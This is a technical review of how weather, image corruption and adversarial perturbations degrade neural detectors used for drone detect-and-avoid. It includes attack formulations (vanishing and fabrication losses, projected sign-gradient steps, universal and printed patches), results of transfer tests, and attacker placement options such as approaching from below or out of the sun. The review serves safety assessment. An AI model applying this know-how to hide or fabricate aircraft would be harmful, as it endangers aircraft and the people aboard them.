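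Levy Birkental and colleagues also compare fog with rain and motion blur, using an earlier test of YOLOv5m. On an easier version of mAP, which requires only 50% overlap, torrential rain reduced the score from 0.956 to 0.479, heavy motion blur to 0.219, and the thickest fog to 0.048. This ranking depends on how severe each team made its worst case, so it doesn't show that fog is inherently more harmful than blur.

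The test is a limited guide to detecting distant aircraft, for two reasons. Most of the drones appeared large, with a median size of 93 pixels in the test images, or about 31 pixels after the detector shrank the frames. The fog was also strongest near the centre of the image, regardless of distance. In real haze, more distant objects both look smaller and lose more contrast.

Levy Birkental and colleagues expected fog to degrade detection of small drones most and concluded that their results did not support this, but the evidence is mixed. With the detector trained on clear images, small drones lost 96% of their score in the thickest fog and large ones lost 97.5%. With the detector trained on foggy images, small drones lost 87% and large ones lost 77%. The researchers call the question inconclusive, partly because they had trained the network only on shrunken images.

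In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of YOLO11, another single-pass detector, on images of small drones seen mostly against the sky, adding fog that varied with estimated distance. Again, recall fell much more than precision. Unlike Levy Birkental and colleagues, they suspect that severe fog also makes boxes less accurate, because the score fell further when it required closer overlap between predicted and true boxes.

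They also warn that β values cannot be compared across studies, because each study measures depth on its own scale. Theirs runs from 0 to 1, so at the greatest depth their lightest fog (β = 0.4) leaves 67% of the contrast and their heaviest (β = 3.6) leaves under 3%. An aircraft 2 km away would keep the same shares of its contrast at visibilities of about 15 km and 1.7 km. The difference between the mild fog loss in AOT-C and the collapse in the drone tests may therefore be due more to fog strength than to the detectors.

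Pouladi and colleagues tried removing fog from images before running the detector. This usually helped a detector trained only on clear images, but detectors trained on fog gained little and sometimes did worse. In one video with the heaviest fog, one of the fog-trained detectors scored 0.578 for tracking on the foggy frames and 0.108 on the defogged ones. The score is 1 for perfect tracking and falls with missed objects, false detections and confused identities. Removing fog can make an image look better to a person while altering the faint edges that the detector relies on.

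### Real weather and the use of several frames

*Evaluation of Spatio-Temporal Small Object Detection in Real-World Adverse Weather Conditions* (van Lier, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, compares three detection methods in real weather. YOLOv8 works on a single colour image. TYOLOv8 is the same kind of network, but takes three greyscale frames, one second apart, in place of the three colour channels. 3FN is a traditional technique that detects differences between frames.

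The targets were people, cyclists, vehicles and animals, not aircraft, and most of the footage came from fixed cameras 30 m above grassy dunes. But the targets averaged 12 to 19 pixels across, which is about the right size for detect-and-avoid, and neither network had been trained on bad weather.

| Conditions | Average target size | Labelled targets | YOLOv8 mAP | TYOLOv8 mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
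| Clear | 12.0 px | 2,506 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Wind above 35 km/h | 15.2 px | 366 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Rain, about 5 mm/h | 19.2 px | 235 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Moderate to heavy haze | 19.3 px | 867 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

TYOLOv8 did better in every condition, and its results varied much less. It coped with moving vegetation and raindrops, which Van Lier and colleagues had expected to confuse a detector that uses motion. Frame differencing produced so many false alarms that they reported no mAP for it.

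The scores are generous because the team enlarged small bounding boxes and required only 25% overlap to count a detection. They measure whether a detector found roughly the right place, which is arguably what matters for a distant aircraft. The paper's text gives YOLOv8's highest score as 0.61, but its results table lists 0.67 in rain.

The table does not isolate the effect of weather, since each condition has different scenes and target sizes. YOLOv8 scored higher in rain than in clear weather, but the targets in clear weather were smaller. Van Lier and colleagues could not identify a relationship between weather and YOLOv8's performance. The comparison between the two networks is more reliable because both processed the same scenes.

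Training with synthetic haze raised YOLOv8's overall score in real haze from 0.59 to 0.64, but its score on targets under 10 pixels fell from 0.42 to 0.39. The same training raised TYOLOv8's score on those targets from 0.66 to 0.77. This suggests that motion can supply information that a single hazy image lacks.

It is less clear how much of this advantage would carry over to a camera on an aircraft. A fixed camera sees a still background, but AirTrack has to align its frames using ground detail, which haze also fades. AirTrack also compares successive frames, typically about a tenth of a second apart, so a distant aircraft has much less time to move between them.

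An aircraft on a collision course is even harder to detect, because it gives a weaker motion cue than one that will pass safely. If both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, each sees the other in a constant direction, so the intruder grows in the image but hardly moves across it.

### Clouds seen from above

In *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*, He, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested eleven detectors on overhead images from DOTA, a dataset of vehicles, ships, aircraft and other objects. In one test they added clouds extracted from satellite photographs, and in another they applied 19 common corruptions at five strengths each. None of the detectors had been trained on corrupted images.

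The detectors kept 79–86% of their clean score under clouds and an average of 52–60% under the 19 common corruptions. Noise was the most harmful category, leaving only 27–35%. Clouds did less damage partly because they covered only part of each image, and detection elsewhere was almost unaffected. In the cloudy areas, the detectors missed more small objects than large ones and produced more false detections.

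In air-to-air images, unlike those in DOTA, clouds can lie behind the intruder as well as in front of it, and an aircraft inside a cloud may be completely hidden. The DOTA percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much clouds would degrade AirTrack's detection.

The DOTA results are more useful for checking AOT-C's finding about detector types. He and colleagues saw no obvious difference in the share of performance that single-pass and two-stage detectors lost. The part of the network that extracts image features made more difference. Replacing it in one two-stage detector with a newer design of similar size raised the share of performance retained under the 19 corruptions from 52% to 64%. The YOLO family's advantage in AOT-C may therefore come from particular models or training methods, and a single-pass design would not guarantee robustness.

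### Average conditions and chosen conditions

Benchmark scores are usually averages. He and colleagues average over every corruption and strength:

mPC = mean over corruptions c and strengths s of AP(c, s)

where AP(c, s) is the detector's score under that corruption at that strength. Their best detector scored 76.7 on clean images and 45.9 by this measure. Under its worst corruption, a simulated zoom blur, it scored only 18.1. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a large benchmark of vision networks, instead uses the lowest score across all corruptions at a given strength.

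The lowest score is more relevant to an attacker, who can wait for bad conditions. Suppose a system leaves a risk ratio of 0.20 in clear air and is useless in haze, where the ratio is 1. If haze accounts for 5% of the encounters that would otherwise end in an NMAC, the overall ratio is

0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24

This is within the 0.30 limit that the 2023 edition of F3442 sets for non-cooperative intruders. But avoidance is not effective against an intruder that approaches only in haze. The operator could avoid this risk by not flying in haze, but would then have fewer flying days.

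It is harder to stop an attacker from choosing a direction of approach. ViSafe failed far more often in simulation when the intruder was below the horizon, so an attacker could gain an advantage by approaching from below, without painting anything or knowing about the network. The encounters were between drones and involved no attack, so the benefit to an attacker is inferred from the measured detection failures.

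An intruder could also approach out of the sun, although the effect described here is inferred from optics. The sun's disc is about 0.53° across, or 21 pixels in a camera like AirTrack's, so a small helicopter seen head-on at 700 m would fit inside it. Light scattered in the lens and the air spreads the glare much further, reducing contrast and pushing sky pixels towards the maximum value of 255. If the glare extended 5° from the sun, an intruder 700 m away could be about 60 m off the line from the camera to the sun and still be within the glare.

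The attacker would still have to line up with the sun vertically. With the sun 10° above the horizon, the intruder would have to be about 120 m above the ownship at a range of 700 m, then descend as it closed in. Outside the worst glare, backlighting could help the detector by making the aircraft a dark silhouette.

Conditions can also combine, as when haze and motion blur both reduce contrast. Most benchmarks don't cover such cases because they apply one corruption at a time. *Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions* (2024), a study of object tracking in drone video, does include composite corruptions.

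### Why robustness to corruption is not robustness to attack

A detector could pass every test described so far and still fail against an optimised perturbation. In the toy model, an optimised change of 8 grey levels in each of 1,250 pixels affects the score as much as typical random changes of about 283 levels per pixel. That is more than the full range of an 8-bit image, so no noise test could reproduce the attack.

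Haze and brightness changes vary smoothly across an image, and a detector can learn to ignore them without becoming less sensitive to other patterns. For example, if a detector responds only to the difference between an object and its surroundings, brightening every pixel equally does not change its score. An attacker would instead look for a pattern the detector still responds to.

Results from SemSegBench & DetecBench support this distinction, but they come from networks that label every pixel in everyday scenes, not from detectors of distant aircraft. One of these networks, InternImage, handled corruptions better than the others but was not robust to L∞-bounded attacks, which limit the change to each pixel. At ε = 8/255, these attacks made almost all the networks fail completely. Robustness to corruption correlated with robustness to attack only for attacks that instead limit the combined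 size of all the pixel changes, and even then not strongly.

Training a detector for haze might make some attacks easier. To find an aircraft that has lost 70% of its contrast, the detector must respond to fainter differences, so an attacker could create a false aircraft with a fainter pattern. Levy Birkental and colleagues found that a larger share of their fog-trained detector's reports were false in clear air. They did not attack the detector, so whether fog training makes it easier for an attacker to fabricate an aircraft remains untested.

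## What have digital perturbations done to detectors of small, distant targets?

Nobody appears to have published an adversarial attack on a network that finds other aircraft for detect-and-avoid, though a small study of drone-to-drone detection could easily have gone unnoticed. For now, the likely effect on a system such as AirTrack can only be inferred from attacks on other detectors.

The most relevant of those attacks targeted ground vehicles filmed from 1 to 4.5 km away. A faint pattern added to every frame cut the detector's mAP by 78–100%, depending on the distance. However, the attacker had the detector's weights and could change every pixel it received. Similar attacks have often done much less damage to detectors whose weights the attacker did not have.

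### How a vanishing attack works

Many detectors, including the single-pass YOLOv3, consider a large number of candidate boxes in each image. They give each box an objectness score ô, which is the estimated probability that the box contains an object. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, list the objectness loss as one of the usual parts of a detector's training objective. Summed over all boxes, it is

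L = −Σ [yᵢ log ôᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − ôᵢ)]

where yᵢ is 1 if box i really contains an object and 0 if it does not. Training lowers this loss by adjusting the network's weights.

A vanishing attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The attacker sets every yᵢ to 0, as if the correct answer were an empty scene, which leaves

L_empty = −Σ log(1 − ôᵢ)

A box with a score of 0.9 adds 2.3 to this sum and one with a score of 0.1 adds 0.1, so the quickest way to lower the sum is to suppress the boxes with the highest confidence scores.

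The network's gradient shows how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker uses only its sign, and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient for every pixel of the current image.
2. Darken each pixel by a small step α if brightening it would raise the loss, and brighten it by α if brightening would lower the loss.
3. Move any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to that limit. This is called projection.

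In symbols, with Π for the projection,

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ − α × sign(∇L_empty(xₜ))]

Suppose ε is 8 grey levels, α is 2, and a pixel starts at 120. If its gradient stays positive, the pixel reaches 112 after four steps and remains there. Unlike in the linear toy model, the attacker has to recompute the gradient as the image changes.

An attacker makes a universal perturbation by updating a single pattern over many training images. Raising L_empty instead of lowering it gives a fabrication attack. TOG, a family of attacks published in 2020, applies these methods to the detector's full training loss, which also covers the position and class of each box.

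In *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021) applied an earlier, simpler one-step method to infrared images of ten types of target, some up to 3.4 km away. They trained a network to tell targets from clutter in crops of 40 by 74 pixels, then slid it across larger frames to produce a heatmap. The network was over 99% accurate on clean crops, but its performance fell by more than 40% when they perturbed the area around each target.

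This was an early sign that infrared detectors of distant targets are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, like other neural networks. It is weak evidence about faint perturbations, because Osahor and Nasrabadi do not say which ε produced the 40%, and they tested values from below 0.001 to 1. Their crops were also about six times the area of the average labelled object in the AOT dataset.

### What would change for AirTrack

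AirTrack's heatmap serves the same purpose as an objectness score, so an attacker could replace ô with the heatmap value Ĥ. The rest of this account is an inference from the system's design.

Lowering an aircraft's peak in the full-frame heatmap may not hide it, because in a nearly empty frame even a weak peak might remain among the four strongest, and the crop detector could then find the aircraft. A reliable attack would therefore target both detectors, or the false-alarm classifier.

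Since a false aircraft has to pass every stage, the attacker could create one by lowering

L_fake = −log Ĥ_full − log Ĥ_crop − log p_aircraft

where the terms come from the full-frame detector, the crop detector and the classifier. If the classifier gives the false aircraft a probability of 0.01, its term alone adds 4.6, however well the attack fools the two detectors. The choice of crops is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, but the attacker can decide in advance where the false aircraft will be and compute the gradients for a crop around that spot.

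Frame alignment poses a separate problem for a universal pattern, which stays fixed in the image while the scene moves. After AirTrack aligns its two frames, the two copies of the pattern no longer line up. In a turn of 21 degrees per second filmed at ten frames per second, they would be about 84 pixels apart. An attacker could train the pattern to work at many offsets, but nobody has measured how much this would weaken it.

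It is unclear how much protection a second stage gives. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments in which two-stage detectors were harder to attack than single-pass ones, and they attribute this partly to features that each depend on a smaller area of the image. But white-box attacks have reduced the score of Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, almost to zero, as described below. Unlike Faster R-CNN, AirTrack has a separately trained classifier, so results for Faster R-CNN may not apply to it.

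### A test at 1 to 4.5 km

TNO, which later ran the real-weather comparison, also ran the long-range test most similar to this case. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) used video of nine vehicles, including a tank, several other armoured vehicles, a pickup truck and an SUV. Each vehicle drove in a circle 100 m across, so the camera saw it from every side. The footage covered eight ranges, in visible light by day and in mid-wave infrared by day and night.

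They trained a separate YOLOv3 detector for each of these three sets, then used TOG to compute a universal perturbation against it. They call this perturbation a patch, although it covers the whole frame.

The first experiment compared different values of ε on the daytime infrared footage. Without a perturbation, mAP was 0.59 and recall was 0.70. At ε = 4/255, mAP fell to 0.39 but recall did not. At 8/255, mAP was 0.03 and recall was 0.04. The remaining tests used 8/255 because stronger patterns were easier to see. Small differences in results between neighbouring values of ε probably mean little, since each ε had a separately trained pattern and recall was lower at 5/255 than at 6/255.

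In the second experiment, they trained the pattern only on footage from 1,500 m and applied it at the other seven ranges:

| Range | mAP, clean | mAP, perturbed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.86 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 2,000 m | 0.81 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 2,500 m | 0.69 | 0.15 | 78% |
| 3,000 m | 0.48 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 3,500 m | 0.50 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 4,000 m | 0.40 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 4,500 m | 0.10 | 0.00 | 100% |

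The paper's abstract gives the median reduction as above 95%, but the median of these seven figures is 90%. The reduction at 4,500 m also means little, because the detector hardly worked at that distance even without the perturbation.

Although the training images came from a single range, the team randomly resized them to between 75% and 150% of their original size, so a vehicle at 1,500 m could appear as large as one at 1,000 m or as small as one at 2,000 m. The results from 2,500 m outwards therefore show how the pattern performs at unfamiliar sizes. It still worked at those ranges, although somewhat less well from 2,500 to 3,500 m.

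The pattern also worked on vehicles it had not been trained on. When trained on only one armoured vehicle and the SUV, it cut the average mAP for the other seven by 97% in daytime infrared, 87% in night-time infrared and 75% in visible light. The visible-light figure is the most relevant to AirTrack, which uses ordinary cameras. The attack did not hide every vehicle in visible light, as the detector still scored 0.41 on an eight-wheeled armoured carrier and 0.33 on a self-propelled gun.

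The test setup probably favoured the attacker, so the reported results may overstate what an attack on the camera stream could do. The footage was greyscale, but YOLOv3 takes three colour channels, so the team copied each image into all three and trained a perturbation with three channels. An attacker who could alter only the greyscale video, before this copying, would have to make the same change in every channel.

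### Is the pattern worse than noise?

Van Lier and colleagues ran two controls. Uniform random noise with the same ε reduced mAP by less than 1% on average. The trained pattern with its values shuffled reduced mAP by 16%, compared with 89% before shuffling.

The shuffled pattern is a better control than uniform noise because it keeps the perturbation's pixel values and changes only their arrangement. Uniform noise within ±8 grey levels has a root-mean-square (RMS) strength of only 4.6 levels, whereas signed gradient steps tend to push pixels towards the limit of 8. The difference between 16% and 89% therefore shows that the arrangement causes most of the damage.

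In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on everyday photographs, testing attacks and random disturbances of equal RMS strength on Faster R-CNN. All four TOG attacks, including vanishing and fabrication, substantially lowered the detector's score at strengths of 2 or less and brought it close to zero at 4 and above. Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) had no effect at strengths up to 2.

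Noise can be far more damaging when targets are tiny. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Infrared Small Target Detection Robustness with Bi-Level Adversarial Framework*, tested networks that mark the pixels of small infrared targets. One network, DNANet, lost 78% of its score under Gaussian noise, 62% under motion blur and 21% under changes in brightness. The score measures how well the marked pixels overlap the true ones, so if the network finds a target of only a few pixels but misjudges its outline, the score still falls sharply. Detections may therefore have fallen by less than the score did.

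The word "adversarial" in that paper's title refers to a training method in which a second network picks the most harmful corruption for each image. Liu and colleagues did not compute perturbations pixel by pixel. Their results give reason not to assume that noise is as harmless to the detection of a distant aircraft as it was to the detection of vehicles in the TNO footage, but they provide little evidence about optimised attacks.

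Görnhardt and colleagues also tried to recognise attacks with a monitor that looks for inconsistencies in the detector's output. Vanishing attacks were by far the hardest to recognise. The monitor caught only 1.7% of these attacks when its alarm was set to go off on 5% of clean images. They explain that a strong vanishing attack makes the network more confident that it is looking at background, which leaves fewer suspicious objects to examine.

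This problem could be worse for detect-and-avoid, because the correct output for most frames is empty. Checking the image itself may work better. Van Lier and colleagues did not build such a check, but they point out that their pattern adds fine detail that a camera's optics would not normally produce. The pattern might therefore show up as a larger compressed file or in an analysis of the image's spatial frequencies.

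### Attacking a detector without its weights

A black-box attack developed on a substitute model works only if the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also works on the original model. Van Lier and colleagues tested transfer by applying the pattern made for each type of footage to the other two. The table shows the average reduction in mAP.

| Pattern trained on | Infrared, day | Infrared, night | Visible light, day |
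|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light, day | 7% | 2% | 75% |

These results reflect changes in both the detector and the type of image, because each type of footage had its own detector. The detectors shared an architecture and started from the same pre-trained weights, so the poor transfer suggests that a substitute needs to be very similar to the original.

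An attack may not transfer well even between two implementations of the same architecture. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, generated TOG's image-specific vanishing attack on one implementation of YOLOv3 and tested it on another. The attack reduced mAP from 79% to 17% on the first implementation, but only from 76% to 67% on the second.

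Newer attacks transfer much better. Winter and colleagues tested several of them on detectors trained on one set of everyday photographs and evaluated on another. The most effective was OSFD, which distorts the features a detector extracts from the image. The table gives the relative loss in mAP. The column headings show which detector was used to create the attack.

| Detector under attack | Feature extractor | Attack made on YOLOv3 | Attack made on Faster R-CNN | Attack made on Mask R-CNN |
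|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Convolutional | 91% (white-box) | 70% | 67% |
| Faster R-CNN | Convolutional | 91% | 96% (white-box) | 90% |
| DETR | Convolutional | 90% | 93% | 90% |
| YOLOX | Convolutional | 84% | 70% | 76% |
| Mask R-CNN | Transformer | 86% | 78% | 99% (white-box) |
| DINO | Transformer | 27% | 15% | 40% |

A convolutional network applies small filters across the image, while a transformer can relate distant parts of the image directly. Only DINO resisted strongly in tests by Winter and colleagues, so their conclusion that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors is too broad. DETR, a transformer detector that uses a convolutional network to extract features, lost about 90%. Mask R-CNN, fitted with a transformer feature extractor, lost 78–86% to attacks made on convolutional detectors.

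DINO degraded most under the attack made using Mask R-CNN, which has a smaller version of DINO's feature extractor. DINO may therefore have resisted the attacks partly because none was made using a closely similar detector. Choosing a transformer for detect-and-avoid on this evidence would be risky, especially as transformer-based detectors were among those that degraded most under ordinary corruption in AOT-C.

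The benchmark also has no dedicated vanishing attack, because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with published code. Its only universal attack, PhantomSponges, adds false objects while trying to preserve the real detections, and it reduced mAP by less than 20% on every detector.

OSFD computes a new perturbation for every image, which took an average of 44 seconds on the team's graphics card. ViSafe's fastest flight encounter left about 13 seconds between expected detection and the collision point. To use OSFD on live video, an attacker would have to make it hundreds of times faster or find a way to compute the perturbations in advance.

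Image resizing can also weaken an attack. Winter and colleagues tested AFOG, an attack designed for transformers, on DETR. mAP fell to 13% at the image size used to compute the attack, but only to 67% after they resized the perturbed image to its original dimensions. This suggests that an attacker would need to know how a system prepares its images. ViSafe halves the width and height of each frame, which could largely average out an alternating light-and-dark pattern computed for the full-size image. A pattern computed for the smaller image might survive.

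### Printed patterns seen from above

An attacker using a physical patch does not need to alter the video, but the patch has to work within a small part of the scene. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on car roofs seen by an overhead camera and a drone. The attacker optimised the patches to have smooth shapes, so that low image resolution would not blur away their effect.

The table shows the detector's average confidence that each car is an object. Detectors usually report an object when this confidence is above 0.5. Fine-tuning means further training on images from the site. The standard patch targets the original YOLOv3 detector, while an adapted patch targets the fine-tuned or ARMOR-trained version.

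| Images | Detector | No patch | Standard patch | Adapted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead camera | Original YOLOv3 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Overhead camera | Fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Overhead camera | ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Drone | Original YOLOv3 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Drone | Fine-tuned | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Drone | ARMOR | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

A random patch reduced the original detector's confidence in the drone images only from 0.78 to 0.66. As in the TNO test, most of the loss of confidence therefore came from the optimised pattern rather than from covering part of the target.

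ARMOR is a training method that blacks out the background in some images and places random patches on the cars. It helped considerably, but the strongest adapted attack still lowered average confidence on the overhead images to 0.48, just below the usual threshold.

Wang and colleagues also printed the standard patch and fixed it to real cars. With the patch attached, confidence was 0.01 for the original detector, 0.38 for the fine-tuned detector and 0.75 for ARMOR. In motion-blurred images, the printed patch still reduced the original detector's confidence from 0.92 to 0.11, presumably because the patch was large enough in the image for its coarse shapes to survive the blur.

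The attack was again weaker when transferred to a different network. A patch made for YOLOv3 reduced the average confidence of a fine-tuned YOLOv11n, a much smaller detector, from 0.66 to 0.55. The detector still found a typical car, but its confidence for some cars may have fallen below the threshold.

### What carries over to an aircraft in the sky

A single pattern would probably work at many ranges against aircraft too. In the TNO test, the largest vehicles appeared about 4.5 times as wide as the smallest, and an intruder's apparent width grows by about the same factor as it approaches from 2,000 m to 450 m. A convolutional detector applies the same filters everywhere in the frame, so a repeating texture that suppresses detections in one place may do so in others. The pattern would not need to fit the shape of a particular aircraft.

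It is harder to say how large the effect would be for distant aircraft. Van Lier and colleagues report their results by range, not by size in pixels, so their vehicles may have been much larger in the image than a distant aircraft. The vehicles also appeared against the ground, while most intruders in AirTrack's training data appeared against the sky. Van Lier and colleagues add that it is unknown how well such a pattern would work against detectors that use several frames to find small objects, as AirTrack does with two.

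The bound of ε = 8/255, which the TNO team chose to keep perturbations hard to see, is large compared with a faint intruder's contrast against the sky. A helicopter that differs from the sky by 40 grey levels at close range would differ by only 12 at 2 km when visibility is 5 km. An attacker who knew where it was in each frame could reduce that difference to 4 by shifting its pixels 8 levels towards the sky, the most the bound allows, without needing a gradient. At 700 m in the same haze, the helicopter would differ by about 26 levels, so the same change would leave 18 and the attacker would have more need of an optimised pattern.

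The car-roof results are much less relevant at these distances. A roof seen from a drone is a broad, flat surface facing the camera, whereas the front of a light aircraft's cabin is only about three pixels wide at 700 m, which is too small for the smooth shapes Wang and colleagues used. A similar patch on an aircraft might work at a few hundred metres or less, but AirTrack would normally have detected the aircraft well before then.

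## Where could an attacker place a perturbation, and what can be done from each place?

An attacker who never touches the ownship can change only a small part of its camera images, or a larger part only briefly. Lasting control over the images requires access to the ownship's lenses or electronics, and an attacker with that access usually has simpler ways to cause a collision.

The table compares five places where an attacker could put a perturbation. Its distances and times assume a camera like AirTrack's, with a focal length of about 2,285 pixels, pointed horizontally from a drone 120 m above the ground. The motives are inferences, because none of the attacks described below was aimed at a detect-and-avoid system.

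| Place | Pixels under the attacker's control | Range | Duration | Access needed | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's skin | The intruder's own, about 100 for a small helicopter at 700 m | Detail appears only within about 250 m | The whole encounter | The intruder | Ramming the ownship, or hiding from military surveillance |
| Another flying object | That object's own | Within about 80 m for a half-metre panel | As long as it keeps its position | A second aircraft | Diverting or bringing down a drone |
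| Ground below | Part of the view below the horizon | 270 m or more ahead | About 14 seconds at 60 knots | A roof or field near the route | Keeping drones away |
| Lens, or light reaching it | Blurred areas or spots of light, in one camera's image | Does not depend on the intruder's range | Until someone cleans the lens, or the beam moves off | The lens, or a clear line to it | Sabotage |
| Image stream | All of them | Does not depend on the intruder's range | As long as the access lasts | The ownship's hardware or software | Sabotage or extortion |

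### The intruder's skin

A pattern painted on the intruder travels with it and requires no access to the ownship. However, the attacker can't choose which detector the intruder will meet, so the pattern would have to work on networks the attacker has never seen. Attacks are often weaker against such networks.

Most pilots also have little motive to hide their aircraft from a drone, because doing so endangers them. A system that just meets the 2023 limit for non-cooperative traffic prevents 70% of the NMACs that would otherwise happen. A crewed aircraft that defeats the system loses this protection and gains little, since a drone that detects it moves out of the way. The main exception is the operator of an uncrewed, expendable intruder who wants a collision.

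A pattern could also cause harm by accident. Several of the studies below try to hide military equipment from surveillance software. An aircraft painted for that purpose might also be harder for a civilian drone to detect.

#### Simulated patches on aircraft

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) digitally pasted patches onto aircraft in overhead images from the DOTA dataset. They optimised the patches against YOLOv2, an older single-pass detector, and compared each one with a random-noise patch of the same size.

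The table gives average precision, the single-class version of mAP. The score without a patch is 100% by definition because the team used the detector's own results on the original images as the correct answers.

| Patch | With random noise | With an optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% |

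The small patch gives the clearest evidence that the pattern itself matters, since a noise patch of the same size did little harm. The large patch did more damage, but about half of it came from covering part of the aircraft.

Colour seems to have helped the attack. When Adhikari and colleagues muted the small patch's colours to make it less conspicuous, it became much less effective. AirTrack's greyscale images would remove colour altogether, although an attacker could optimise a pattern for greyscale from the start.

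Nobody printed these patches, and researchers disagree about whether they could be used on a real aircraft. Adhikari and colleagues report that the large patch was a fifth as wide and as tall as the box around the aircraft, and the small one a tenth. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets From Computer Vision*, object that the patches covered much of the aircraft and extended past its edges, so they would not fit on a real one.

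Wise and Plested's own test is the closest in subject to detect-and-avoid, because some of its aircraft were in flight. They attacked the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN using five photographs, including one of an aircraft in clear sky and one with cloud. Their optimised patches reduced mAP from almost 100% to 6.7%, while plain white or black patches left it at about 69%. The optimised patches were also closer in colour to the aircraft than those from an existing method that worked about as well.

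This is still far from an attack on AirTrack. Wise and Plested optimised a separate patch for each photograph, so their result doesn't show whether one pattern could work throughout an approach. They also cropped the images during optimisation until the patch filled 20–30% of the picture, whereas the average labelled object in the AOT dataset fills about 0.01% of the frame.

#### Patches that are easy to detect

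A patch can hide an aircraft from one network and reveal it to another. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, trained a detector to look for ten existing patches, including some from the 2020 study. It found them almost perfectly in satellite images, with an F1 score of 0.999. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false detections.)

He then made 24 new patches, many of them partly transparent, to hide cars, vans, buses and trucks in images taken by drones. The patches lowered the average F1 score for vehicles from 0.55 to 0.38. But a second detector, trained to look for patches, averaged 0.68 on them, 24% higher than the vehicles' score without patches. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to find.

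Two black-and-white patches were exceptions. They lowered the vehicle score to 0.25 and 0.38, while the patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on them. Van Etten suggests the patch detector missed them because they looked so different from the ten patches in its training set. A patch detector may therefore be a poor defence against a new style of patch.

A patch detector would be useful even if it could not identify the aircraft under the patch, because the ownship needs to avoid whatever is carrying it. It would help only at close range, since a pattern too small to affect the main detector is probably also too small to recognise.

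#### Printed patches on cars

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, attacked a YOLOv3 car detector whose weights they had. They put printed patches on the roofs of cars and strips on the ground around them, then filmed a street from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m.

The table shows the average share of the detector's original confidence that remained. The digital and printed figures were averaged slightly differently, so small differences between them mean little.

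| Patch and scene | Digital, random pattern | Digital, optimised | Printed, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof, street | 71% | 29% | 20–34% |
| Around the car, street | 78% | 19% | 43–75% |
| On the roof, car park | 49% | 12% | 21–75% |

Printed patches still lowered the detector's confidence, but by much less predictable amounts. For the same white car in sunlight, confidence fell to 29% of its unpatched value in the street and 75% in the car park. Cars in the car park typically scored above 0.9 without a patch, and 75% of 0.9 is 0.67, still above the usual detection threshold of 0.5.

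The outdoor tests also had no random printed patch for comparison. In the digital car-park test, a random pattern halved the detector's confidence, so covering the roof probably caused some of the outdoor effect.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (June 2026), Woo and Lee describe tests of printed patches, but they credit the table of results to Du and colleagues, whose scores and numbers of video frames are identical. The paper should not count as a second outdoor test that confirms the first.

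Woo and Lee's digital results help separate the effect of a patch's pattern from the effect of covering the roof. The detector's mAP was 56.2% on clean images of the street, 20.0% with a random patch on the roof and 6.0% with an optimised one, so covering the roof accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total loss. The covering effect may not carry over to a distant aircraft, which has hardly any visible surface detail to cover.

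They also made the patterns for the ground around the car progressively smoother. Moderately smooth patterns reduced the detector's confidence by about 80%, but a pattern that was nearly a single colour reduced it by only 47%. At long range, blur and pixel size would smooth a pattern painted on an aircraft in much the same way.

Whether preparing a patch for bad weather makes it more effective depends on the measure, although Woo and Lee conclude, as Du and colleagues did, that it does not. Patches prepared for weather reduced average confidence less than unprepared patches in nearly every comparison, but they gave a lower mAP in all six. For an approaching aircraft, whether the detector reports it at all matters more than the detector's average confidence.

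#### How large these patches would look in the air

Van Etten's drone images give a rough idea of the sizes at which such patches have worked. The median labelled object was 34 pixels across, though that includes pedestrians as well as vehicles. A patch covering a fifth of an object that size would be about 15 pixels wide.

The table places the patches from the two earlier studies on an intruder, using the side view of a Cessna 172 for the simulated patches.

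| Patch | Real size | Size in the image at 700 m | Range at which it is 15 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adhikari and colleagues, small | 0.82 × 0.27 m | 2.7 × 0.9 px | 125 m |
| Adhikari and colleagues, large | 1.64 × 0.54 m | 5.4 × 1.7 px | 250 m |
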